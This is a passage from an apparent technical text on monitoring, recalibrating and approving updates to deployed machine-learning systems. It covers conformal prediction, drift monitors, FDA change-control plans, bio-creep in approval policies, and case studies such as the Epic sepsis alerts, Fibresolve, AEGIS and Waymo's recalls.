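In *Available Guardrails* (September 2026), Priye, Wang and colleagues measured these limits in selective prediction. A selective predictor answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes the case on. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its precision is the share of those answers that are right. The researchers set thresholds so that a statistical test on labelled data could certify a precision of at least 90 percent. They then tested a model that sorts user requests by topic, changing the data in controlled ways.

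One change raised the prevalence of requests outside the model's topics to 30 percent. Precision fell to 75.3 percent under the old thresholds. Reweighting the calibration data with the exact new prevalence brought precision back up to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered only 45.5 percent of requests. With an estimated prevalence, the system answered 68.7 percent of requests, but precision reached only 86.7 percent, which was below the target.

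The concept-shift test turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Reweighting cannot repair this kind of shift. At 5 percent severity, new labels restored precision to 91.3 percent, with coverage of 51.7 percent. At 10 percent, the procedure could not certify any threshold, so the system answered nothing.

The study also tested a monitor that labelled 5 percent of requests and checked two signals at 40 points. It detected a 2.5 percent concept shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3 percent of cases. Users receive many of the wrong answers before such a monitor raises an alarm.

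Small shifts in the yard's error rate take many labelled cases to detect. Suppose the rate rises from 5 to 7.5 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this with a single test at the 5 percent significance level, the plant needs about 540 independent labelled cases. If it checks repeatedly and splits the permitted false-alarm risk over 80 tests, any one test needs about 1,370 cases for the same chance of detection. At ten labelled encounters a day, collecting enough cases would take 54 days for the single test and 137 days for one of the repeated tests. Labelled samples are useful for tracking slow changes, but the vehicle needs a faster monitor to prevent an imminent collision.

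### Predicting a safety violation

Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, argue that engineers should monitor the safety requirement itself, because many shifts do no harm and people learn to ignore a monitor that constantly raises false alarms. Lin, Dutta and colleagues developed a method in which a model predicts how the system will move over the next few moments. The monitor then calculates the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle, subtracts the required distance, and raises an alarm if the result is smaller than a margin for prediction error. For example, if a vehicle must stay one metre from people and the predicted gap is 1.4 metres, the result is 0.4 metres, so a monitor with a margin of 0.5 metres would raise an alarm.

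Within moments, the monitor can compare its prediction with what happened, so it gets labels without anyone reviewing frames. When its errors are large, the method saves those examples and trains an additional predictor on them.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated cars. One drove through hallways with a 21-beam laser scanner, and the researchers removed some of the beams or added noise. The other had trained with one other vehicle and was tested on a track with up to five. With five beams missing, the simplest version of the method, with no margin for error, warned of 48 percent of violations. The complete method did better than the alternatives in nearly all the tests.

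The monitor assumes perfect knowledge of the system's position and of every obstacle. If the factory vehicle's camera fails to detect a worker, the monitor cannot predict the distance to that worker and gives no warning. It can warn of a dangerous path around known obstacles, but catching perception errors requires another sensor. In the tests, it also predicted only five time steps ahead, which may be too short for a heavy vehicle. Each additional predictor changes the monitor, so someone has to validate the changed version.

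### How adaptive conformal prediction sets the margin

The margin in this method comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a range for the next outcome. In the yard, engineers would collect past differences between the predicted and the actual gap. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than 0.5 metres in only 10 percent of cases, a margin of 0.5 metres should hold about 90 percent of the time. This guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones closely enough that their order carries no information, which would no longer be true in the first foggy week of autumn.

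Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a correction that needs no assumption about the data:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 0.1, and α(t) is the working value that sets the margin at time t. The error term err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the margin. Each success raises α(t) by 0.0005, which narrows the margin, so nine successes offset one miss.

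The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates:

α(T+1) − α(1) = γ × Σ(α − err(t))

The left side cannot grow without limit. If α(t) falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite, so no more misses can occur and α(t) rises again. If it goes above 1, every outcome counts as a miss and α(t) falls. It follows that

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

If α(t) starts at 0.1, the right side is 181/T. After 18,100 predictions, or about half an hour at ten a second, the average miss rate must be within one percentage point of 10 percent. This holds for any sequence of data, including one an adversary chose.

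The method worked well when Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how strongly share prices would fluctuate. They compared it with a version that kept α(t) fixed. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed version failed for the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target, measured over windows of 500 trading days.

A half-hour average can be exactly on target and still not protect a person who is five metres ahead now. If fog suddenly makes every prediction too optimistic, α(t) can start at 0.1 and fall for 23 misses in a row before the margin becomes infinite. At ten predictions a second, this takes 2.3 seconds, and at full speed the vehicle travels almost seven metres in that time.

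A monitor can meet the guarantee without being useful. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) note in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that ranges can meet the long-run target without containing any information about the data. For example, a monitor that repeatedly gave nine infinite ranges and then an empty one would have a miss rate of exactly 10 percent.

Even when the data are stable, a constant step size keeps the true miss probability fluctuating around its target, because each new observation moves α(t). Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that some of this fluctuation is unavoidable. They consider methods whose average miss rate after T predictions stays within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on any data. When the data are stable, such a method can match the moment-to-moment accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction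 if β is at most 1/2, but must lose some of that accuracy if β is larger. A constant step size corresponds to β = 1.

Chance alone makes the number of misses vary. In 10,000 independent predictions with a true miss rate of 10 percent, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 30. A method that forces the count to stay closer to the expected 1,000 has to use margins that are too wide at some moments and too narrow at others. Engineers can shrink the step size over time, which reduces the fluctuations but also slows the response to the next shift.

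Late feedback weakens the guarantee further. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) keeps the long-run result by running several interleaved sequences of updates, one for each step of delay. Each sequence gets only a fraction of the data, so a delay of five steps extends the half-hour in the yard to about two and a half hours.

A 10 percent miss rate is also far too high for a braking function. With a target of 1 in 1,000 and the same step size, the vehicle would need about 200,000 predictions, or 5.6 hours, before the bound guaranteed an average miss rate below 2 in 1,000. Adaptive conformal prediction is a sensible way to adjust a warning margin, but the safety case still needs a separate argument that the vehicle can stop in time when the margin is wrong.

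### When to change a monitor's threshold

Monitors become outdated, as models do. A team should review a monitor after a change in its alarm rate, an incident it missed, a new model or sensor, or a new limit in the ODD. A monitor also needs an expiry date, as the yard record does.

The first task is to find out why the alarms changed, because a fault in the data can look like a real change, as with the music service's listening counts. If the yard's novelty detector starts raising twice as many alarms, the cause may be new vests, a new kind of vehicle or faulty camera firmware. A higher threshold would silence the alarms in all three cases, but it would be reasonable only if the vests were the cause.

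Suppose new lamps raised the rate of false flags from 1 to 4 percent. Engineers can collect ordinary frames under the new lamps and choose a threshold that brings the rate back to 1 percent. The team cannot tell from these frames how many novel objects the detector now misses, so it also has to photograph known novelties under the new lamps and run the detector on them. If the detector finds only 80 percent of them instead of 95, the plant may need a better detector and not just a new threshold.

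Recalibration can also take many labels, especially if the true error rate is close to the limit. Priye and colleagues give an example with 50 groups of cases, each with an error limit of 10 percent. A group with a true error rate of 5 percent needs 450 labelled answers to have an 80 percent chance of being certified, while a group with a rate of 9 percent needs 13,407.

### How a rolling reference hides slow deterioration

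A drift monitor needs a reference, and an old reference eventually causes constant alarms. Winter images, for instance, will differ from a summer reference every year. Many systems therefore use a rolling reference, which contains only recent data. Gibbs and Candès, for example, used the last 1,250 trading days in their share-price test.

A rolling reference can absorb the deterioration that it should reveal. Suppose dust on the vehicle's lens lowers the contrast of the images by 0.5 points a week, from an initial value of 100. The monitor raises an alarm if this week's contrast is more than 5 points below the reference. A fixed reference uses the images from the day of release, and a rolling one uses the average of the previous four weeks:

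| Week | Contrast | Below fixed reference by | Below rolling reference by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 11 | 94.5 | 5.5 | 1.25 |
| 26 | 87 | 13 | 1.25 |
| 52 | 74 | 26 | 1.25 |

The monitor raises an alarm in week 11 with the fixed reference but never raises one with the rolling reference, even after the images have lost a quarter of their contrast.

Adaptive conformal prediction can similarly hide worsening predictions, because the margin grows to keep the miss rate near its target. A team that watches only the miss rate would not notice, so it should also track the margin's width and set a limit for it.

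The plant could keep both references. The rolling one would detect sudden changes, such as a scratched lens, and the fixed one would detect slow changes. To avoid an alarm every winter, the team could store a fixed reference for each season. It should replace a fixed reference only after a test on newly labelled frames shows that the model still meets its acceptance criterion. Otherwise, replacing the reference redefines the deteriorated images as normal.

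Liang and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps collecting calibration data while the distribution looks stable and starts again after it detects drift. This limits the error at each moment as well as on average, if the observations are independent. The algorithm finds a margin that suits the new conditions, but people still have to decide whether the vehicle should operate in them.

### Replacing a model or a monitor

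A new model can invalidate its monitors even if their software stays the same. If the plant replaces model B, a novelty detector built on model B's features can no longer make meaningful comparisons, because the new model computes different features. An output monitor needs a new threshold, since the new model may be more or less confident on the same frames. The visibility sensor does not depend on the model, but its limits do, because they are based on tests of model B, which the team tested only down to 60 metres.

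The team should therefore rerun the monitor's tests with the new model, using ordinary frames to measure false alarms, known novelties to measure misses, and recordings of past incidents to check whether the monitor would have warned in time. It should also test the whole response, because a correct alarm is useless if a software update has changed the message that activates the brakes.

Running the old monitor alongside the new one reduces the risk of a bad replacement. At first the old monitor keeps control of the vehicle's speed, while the new one only records its alarms. Suppose that in two weeks both monitors flag the same 400 events, the old one alone flags another 60, and the new one alone flags another 25. People should review the 60 first, because the plant would lose those alarms after the switch. If the old monitor uses model B's features, the vehicle has to keep running model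 B, which takes computing power.

A parallel trial measures false alarms better than misses. If an unfamiliar object enters the yard about once a month, a two-week trial has about a 60 percent chance of including none, so misses also have to be measured in staged tests with unfamiliar objects.

Such trials would also provide evidence that the field lacks. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated the monitoring in live use.

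### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from its sepsis model after nurses reported that there were too many. The model came from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, and many US hospitals used it. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day:

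| Time relative to first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35 percent, while the number of alerts rose by 43 percent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains part of the rise in alerts as a percentage of patients. But even if none of the absent patients would have caused an alert, the remaining patients would have produced only 953 alerts a day, or 14 percent. The other 410 alerts must have come from a change in the patients or in how the model responded to them.

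The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so it cannot show whether the model had become less accurate. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, and the alerts may have correctly identified that. Wong and colleagues point out that accurate alerts can still disrupt care during staff shortages, and that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts mainly for bacterial sepsis. A monitor that tracked only the model's accuracy could have missed both problems.

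Counting alerts would have revealed the change without labels. With a limit of 12 percent of patients per day, the average across the 24 hospitals would have triggered a review in the second week after the first case, before the largest increase. Individual hospitals, especially the smaller ones, varied more than the average, so each would have needed its own limit.

Wong and colleagues conclude that hospitals must be able to assess and disable such alerts quickly. But pausing the alerts also removes the correct ones, so a full specification would name a substitute, such as the simple clinical rules hospitals used before, and the conditions under which staff may turn the model back on.

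## Approving changes to a deployed model

A hospital that has switched off a failing model still needs a replacement, and the replacement may be worse. Someone has to decide whether to approve the new version, what evidence approval requires, and what to do if it performs worse than expected.

### From trigger to release

Suppose that in January 2027 the factory vehicle fails to detect a person in the yard at 80 metres of visibility, and the person steps aside unhurt. The yard record lists a missed person in fog as a trigger, so the owner has to reopen the decision. Because retraining takes weeks and the model is still in use, the owner first narrows the operational design domain (ODD) by raising the minimum visibility from 60 to 120 metres. Vehicles wait in the hall when visibility is lower.

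The team then does an impact analysis, listing what a new model would affect. Test T-118 measured model B, so a new model needs its own fog test, and every monitor that uses model B's outputs or features needs new thresholds. The braking trials remain valid if the new model processes frames as quickly as model B. The owner can use this list to estimate the cost of the update before anyone trains a model, and may decide that keeping the 120-metre limit is cheaper.

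If the owner goes ahead, the team retrains the model with fog images from the current winter and changes nothing else. If it also altered the network's design, it could not tell which change had caused a new error. The team then runs the old and new models on the same sealed cases and applies the rules it set in advance for repaired and broken cases.

A model that passes goes to a few vehicles first. Say the plant has 20 vehicles and installs the new model on two of them, which together meet 100 people a day. The other 18 act as a control group, because they work in the same weather and crowds. The two vehicles have to cross the yard on foggy days, since two weeks of clear weather would provide no evidence of how the model performs in fog.

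A limited release mostly reveals large faults, such as a message that no longer reaches the brakes. Suppose the old model misses 1 person in 10,000 and the new one misses 1 in 2,000, or five times as many. After ten days and 1,000 encounters, there is only a 39 percent chance that the two vehicles have missed anyone. The small release limits how many people face the new model's faults, but evidence on rare errors has to come from the earlier tests.

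To roll back to the previous version, the team needs the old model, its monitor thresholds and its settings, and should practise restoring them together. It should also decide in advance what will prompt a rollback, because people who have worked on an update for months may explain away its first failures.

Rollback restores the old model, but the environment may have changed since its developers tested it. If the plant has started loading its vehicles with heavier pallets since the update, a model trained for a stopping distance of five metres is no longer safe. Rollback works well when the update itself is bad, but when the environment has changed, the plant may need to slow or stop the vehicles instead.

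### The three parts of a PCCP

Makers of medical devices in the United States usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counts 53,315 applications for such changes to the 1,678 devices approved through the FDA's strictest route, or about 32 per device. The maker of a machine-learning model could have to apply every time it retrained the model.

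A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review a series of future changes together with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new application for each. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year, recommends three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. An invented plan for a sepsis model might contain these entries:

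| Part | Entries |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model once a year on new patients from hospitals that already use it. Inputs and intended use stay the same. Staff install the same version at every hospital |
| Modification protocol | Test on 5,000 sealed patients. Sensitivity may be at most one point below the original version and at most one point below the latest. Release to two hospitals for four weeks, and roll back if more than 12 percent of patients a day cause an alert |
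| Impact assessment | Benefit: the model keeps up with changes in treatment. Risk: more alerts during night shifts. Mitigation: the limit on alerts |

The description of planned changes has to be narrow enough for a reviewer to judge them before they are made. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a legal summary of the August 2025 version, it should list specific, limited and verifiable changes. It should also state how often updates may occur, whether software or people carry them out, and whether every site gets the same update. The invented plan would not cover adding a new blood test as an input. A maker needs a new submission for a change that falls outside the plan or fails its criteria.

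The modification protocol contains most of the engineering. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the version that the 2025 guidance replaced, divides the protocol into four components:

- Data management covers how the maker collects and labels new data, and how it keeps test data away from the developers.
- Retraining practices state which parts of the model may change and what prompts retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the inputs.
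- Performance evaluation sets the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria.
- Update procedures cover installation, information for users and monitoring after release. The FDA also asks whether the maker has criteria or a plan for rollback.

If a change fails its criteria and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. The FDA allows a retest if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. This is reasonable, but a maker could use the exception to repeat a test until the model passes, so the record should include every attempt.

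The impact assessment compares the device with each change alone to the unchanged device. It then considers how the changes affect each other and what they do together, because changes that are harmless individually can cause harm when combined. For example, retraining might make a sepsis model more sensitive, and a new data feed might update patients' readings more often. Each change would add a few alerts, but together they could produce more than the nurses can answer.

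Carvalho and colleagues report that only 15 of the 1,016 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The European Union has no equivalent procedure for medical devices, although under its AI Act, changes that the provider determined in advance do not count as a "substantial modification".

### How acceptable updates add up to a large loss

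An approval rule usually has to tolerate small losses, because no test can prove that two models are exactly equal. A non-inferiority test checks whether the new version is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. If each version may be one point worse than its predecessor, ten approved updates can add up to a ten-point loss. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". The risk is greater for software than for drugs because a company can propose a new model every month.

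In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several approval rules. A new model was acceptable if it was no more than five points worse on either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears), and better on at least one. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated. Each update is acceptable by this definition, but two in a row leave both measures 1.25 points lower.

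The table gives the sensitivity under five policies. The first three result columns are for the final model. The last column gives the average over the whole period, because the policies differed mainly in how quickly they approved improvements.

| Policy | Steadily worse proposals | Alternately better and worse | Retraining on growing data | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
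| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% | 77.9% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 75.3% |
| Limit bad approvals relative to proven gains | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% | 75.7% |

Comparing only with the latest version let sensitivity fall by more than seven points when the proposals kept getting worse. Comparing only with the first version prevented that, but once the model had improved from 69.7 to about 80 percent, the policy allowed the company to lose about half of the gain, because the later models still beat the original.

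The last two policies compare each proposal with every version approved so far and limit errors from repeated testing. Under the first of them, an approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any earlier version. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a window of 15 time points at or below 0.2. Each new proposal uses part of this allowance until its tests drop out of the window. If 15 proposals shared the allowance equally, each would be tested at a significance level of about 0.013 instead of the usual 0.05.

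The tests also run in a fixed order, from the oldest approved version to the newest, and stop at the first failure. This lets the policy make many comparisons per proposal without dividing the allowance further. The second error-controlling policy restores some of the allowance whenever the company proves that a model is better than the previous benchmark, which can speed up approvals for a company with a record of real gains.

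Both policies were slower to approve good models than the rule that compares only with the latest version. When every proposal improved both measures by four points, their average sensitivity was about two points lower than under that rule. Feng and colleagues also concede that the policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

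American rules already contain some protection against bio-creep. In its 2024 text, the FDA recommends testing a modified device against both the original and the last modified version. When a company seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one already on the market, it must compare its device with the older one as it was before any changes under a PCCP. The company can use the changed version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a new submission.

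### Why the guarantees weaken when the data change

These policies estimate how a model will perform next month from its performance in past months. If conditions change but the better model stays better, the policies can still work with somewhat different statistical tests. If the ranking of the models keeps changing, past comparisons provide little information about the next one.

Feng and colleagues also simulated a case in which every proposed model was worse on average than the one in use but better at certain times. The policy that limits the number of bad approvals approved some of these models while they looked good. Average sensitivity over the period was 68.7 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for a frozen model. At the final time point the gap was much wider, 63.3 against 77.3 percent, though this depends partly on where in the cycle the simulation stopped. The factory could make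 the same mistake by testing a new model in February, when it might approve one that is better in fog but worse in the low sun of early summer.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes software that adjusts how readily it approves updates. It tries cautious and optimistic approval strategies on incoming labelled data and gives more weight to those that do well. It can also abstain, in which case the device gives no prediction and a doctor decides alone. If each abstention counts as a fixed loss δ, the method keeps the average loss at or below δ + ε, where ε is a chosen margin.

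This guarantee assumes a known limit on how much any candidate's average loss can change from recent periods to the present one. Past data cannot determine how large future shifts will be, so someone has to choose this limit, as with the radius ρ in distributionally robust optimisation. The method also needs labels for a representative sample in every period, and a safe way to abstain. A diagnostic aid can abstain safely by leaving the decision to a doctor, but a vehicle already moving towards someone has no such option.

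### Fibresolve: two versions, the same 300 patients

Fibresolve is software that looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, in CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network, which also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath.

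Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, compared the two versions in July. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA. They ran version 2 on the same 300 patients as in the original validation, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
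| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points on either measure. Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. Both also include zero, so the study does not show that version 2 is better.

Pairing made the result much more precise. If the researchers had tested each version on a separate group of 300 similar patients, chance differences between the groups would have widened the interval for sensitivity to about −11 to +19 points, hiding most of the difference between the models. Each group would have needed roughly eight times as many patients to match the paired study's precision.

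The two versions disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 percent of the time. The study reports a p-value of 1.00, but that test compares how often each version gave a positive answer, which was 63 times for both, and doesn't measure which version is more accurate.

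A margin of 10 points is wide for a test with 41 percent sensitivity, because a true loss of almost that size would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 finds. The researchers took the margin from the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, so it reflects the size of the first study more than the harm from a missed diagnosis. Repeated losses of this size could be serious, but the plan also sets fixed floors, requiring every version to show sensitivity above 30 percent and specificity above 80 percent. If the company applies the sensitivity floor to all 83 patients with the disease at the 5 percent significance level, the floor protects patients better than the margin does, because a version has to find about 33 of them, only one fewer than version 1 did.

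Reusing the cohort introduces limitations that the confidence interval does not reflect. The patients came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018, so the comparison provides no evidence about newer scanners or later changes in treatment. They came from two US sites, and 86 percent were white, so the second study also lacks any group that the first one missed. IMVARIA also knew how version 1 had performed on these patients. One reuse probably does little harm, but testing more versions on the same patients would make a lucky result more likely. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the study is not a new external validation.

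The company could have run both versions on a new group of patients, which would have kept the benefit of pairing without reusing the cohort. That would have been slow and expensive, because 95 percent of the original patients had a diagnosis supported by surgical tissue, and the median time from first assessment to diagnosis was 213 days. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the old cohort for detecting small differences and add a smaller, recent sample to check for large ones.

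Version 1 also remains in the product as a fallback for patients whose age, sex or lung capacity is unavailable, which was the case for 29 of the 300. This keeps a validated model working and could make a complete rollback easier.

### AEGIS: separate decisions about the new and the old model

Most approval rules cover only the proposed model. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also checks the one already in use. It collects new patient data, retrains the model and issues one of four decisions about the result, and it can separately raise an alarm about the released version.

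AEGIS tests every candidate on a fixed set of patients that never enters the training data. In a demonstration with a sepsis model, the first model's sensitivity on this set, 72.3 percent, served as a permanent reference. The researchers ran 11 rounds, numbered 0 to 10, with these main rules:

| Output | Main rule | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65 percent | 10 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity barely above the floor, or more than 1.5 points below the reference | 7 |
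| Conditional approval, with extra monitoring | Moderate drift in the inputs (a score from 0.30 to 0.70) | 6 |
| Approve | Candidate passes all checks | 0 to 5, 8 and 9 |
| Alarm about the released model | Poor results on new data, or a drift score above 0.90 | 8 and 10 |

In round 10, the researchers fed in 25,000 corrupted records. The retrained model's sensitivity fell to 42.8 percent, so AEGIS rejected it. The released model also failed on these records, which raised the alarm. When both models fail, the hospital needs a fallback that uses neither, such as the simple clinical rules it used before. But someone has to check the records first, because the labels here were wrong and the released model may have been working well on real patients.

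The approval in round 8 is harder to defend. AEGIS approved a candidate with a sensitivity of 69.7 percent, although in the previous round it had sent a slightly better one, at 70.2 percent, to clinical review. The researchers report that simpler rules without the alarm would have sent the round 8 candidate to review too. They argue that the case for replacing a released model is stronger when that model is failing. That is true only if the replacement does better on the new patients, and AEGIS approved the candidate for its results on the fixed set.

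Afdideh and colleagues also applied AEGIS to a model that outlines brain tumours in scans, using real differences between groups of patients. They scored each candidate model from 0 to 1 on how well its outline overlapped with an expert's. Candidates had to score at least 0.676 on the fixed set and at least as well as the last released model. The score reached 0.742 in round 7. AEGIS rejected the candidates from the next five rounds, which scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698.

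Allowing each model to score up to 0.02 below the last release would have reversed every one of these decisions. The model in round 8 would have passed and become the new reference, and the next four would then have passed in turn, for a total loss of 0.044. The floor of 0.676 would not have stopped any of them. A tolerance that most people would consider strict would therefore have led to bio-creep with real scans.

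A fixed test set can also become the wrong standard. While the retrained models' scores on it fell, their scores on each new batch of patients generally rose, from 0.892 in round 7 to 0.931 in round 11. If the new batches resemble the patients the hospital now treats, the rejected models might have served those patients better. The hospital has to decide which patients the device is for before it can choose the right comparison.

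The alarm in the tumour example also needs a better rule. In round 9, AEGIS rejected the candidate and the alarm went off too. A fall in the score on new patients from 0.910 to 0.900 triggered the alarm, but with about 200 patients in each batch, chance alone could easily cause a fall of that size. The published rule compares two successive candidates, so it does not directly measure whether the released model is failing.

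### Detecting a change of hospital

Afdideh and colleagues tested their drift score on real data from two hospitals. It compares 34 patient measurements, one at a time, with those from the first hospital. They drew 100 batches from each hospital at several batch sizes:

| Patients per batch | AUROC | Batches from the second hospital that reached 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
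| 200 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% |

With 100 patients per batch, every batch from the second hospital scored higher than every batch from the first, but none reached the threshold of 0.30. As with the drift tests on chest X-rays, larger batches made the same difference easier to detect, so a threshold is meaningful only for a stated batch size.

None of the 100 batches of each size from the first hospital caused a false alarm. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate at each size could still be as high as about 3 percent. The score also never reached 0.90, so drift from a move to a different hospital would not have raised the alarm by itself.

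All the thresholds are illustrative, and Afdideh and colleagues state that a real device would need limits based on a formal risk analysis. The drift score detects only input shift, so the hospital would need labelled cases to notice a concept shift. The researchers also designed most of the unusual sepsis rounds artificially to produce particular decisions, so these rounds test whether the software follows its rules, not whether the rules protect patients.

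### Freezing a model or updating it

Freezing a model keeps the evidence about it relevant, because the tests, monitor thresholds and safety case all concern the version in use. Staff also learn which mistakes to expect. Updates introduce new errors as well as fixing old ones, and more data do not guarantee a better model, as the falling scores on brain tumours showed. In Feng and colleagues' simulation with changing rankings, the frozen model did better than the model that received controlled updates.

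But the environment can change even when the model is frozen. Feng cites studies in which fixed medical models got worse as patients and clinical practice changed. Outsiders may find such a decline hard to detect, because the FDA's adverse event database collects individual incidents, and no single incident reveals a gradual loss of accuracy. A developer that never updates a model also leaves its known faults in place. After the missed person in the yard, continuing to use model B unchanged in thick fog would be hard to justify.

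The largest gain from updating is also the least typical. In the simulation with growing data, the frozen model reached a sensitivity of 57.4 percent and the updated ones about 95 percent. However, the frozen model was trained on only about 20 patients with 30 variables, so almost any additional data would have helped. Fibresolve's developers started with more than 2,000 patients, and their update raised measured sensitivity by only 3.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

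A team can decide separately how often to retrain a model and how often to release one. It can train and test a candidate every few months but release one only when it repairs a known fault, or when its proven gain justifies the work of running new tests and setting new monitor thresholds. With fewer releases, small losses have fewer chances to add up, and the team can run a larger test on each release. Regular candidates also give the team a recent, tested alternative if the released model starts to fail, provided the candidates still pass their tests.

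## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Most evidence about updates comes from simulations and reused test data. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has left a public record of updates to vehicles in service, because US law requires it to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Calling these reports "recalls" is slightly misleading, because Waymo owns every affected vehicle and installs the new software itself. In three of the six cases below, it had finished installing the software before it filed the report.

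| Subject | Reported | Vehicles | Affected system | Interim restriction | Permanent remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | Fifth generation, before the 7 November 2024 release | None listed | Software, complete by 26 December 2024 |
| School buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth generation, from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release | None listed | Software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
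| Flooded roads | 1 May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generations | Limits based on weather and maps, from 20 April | In development when filed |
| Freeway construction | 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation | Freeway limits, from 19 May | Software, 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations | No freeway driving | In development |
| Manual traffic control | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations | None reported | Software, complete on 6 November 2026 |

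Several rows include the same vehicles, so adding the counts together would count some vehicles more than once. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles for November and treats each recall as covering the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report of 3,871 vehicles, but that number is from the June recall.

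The oldest recall affected 1,212 driving systems whose software could let a car hit chains, gates and similar barriers, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). NHTSA says Waymo had repaired them all by 26 December 2024, more than four months before the public recall.

### School buses and the August 2025 release

American drivers must generally stop and wait for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software could then wrongly classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car would drive on to clear the road. Waymo gives this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

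This was a regression that a test of the new prediction method alone could easily have missed. The fault appeared only when the new predictions fed into an older rule, so a regression test would have had to run the whole system in a scene with a school bus to catch it.

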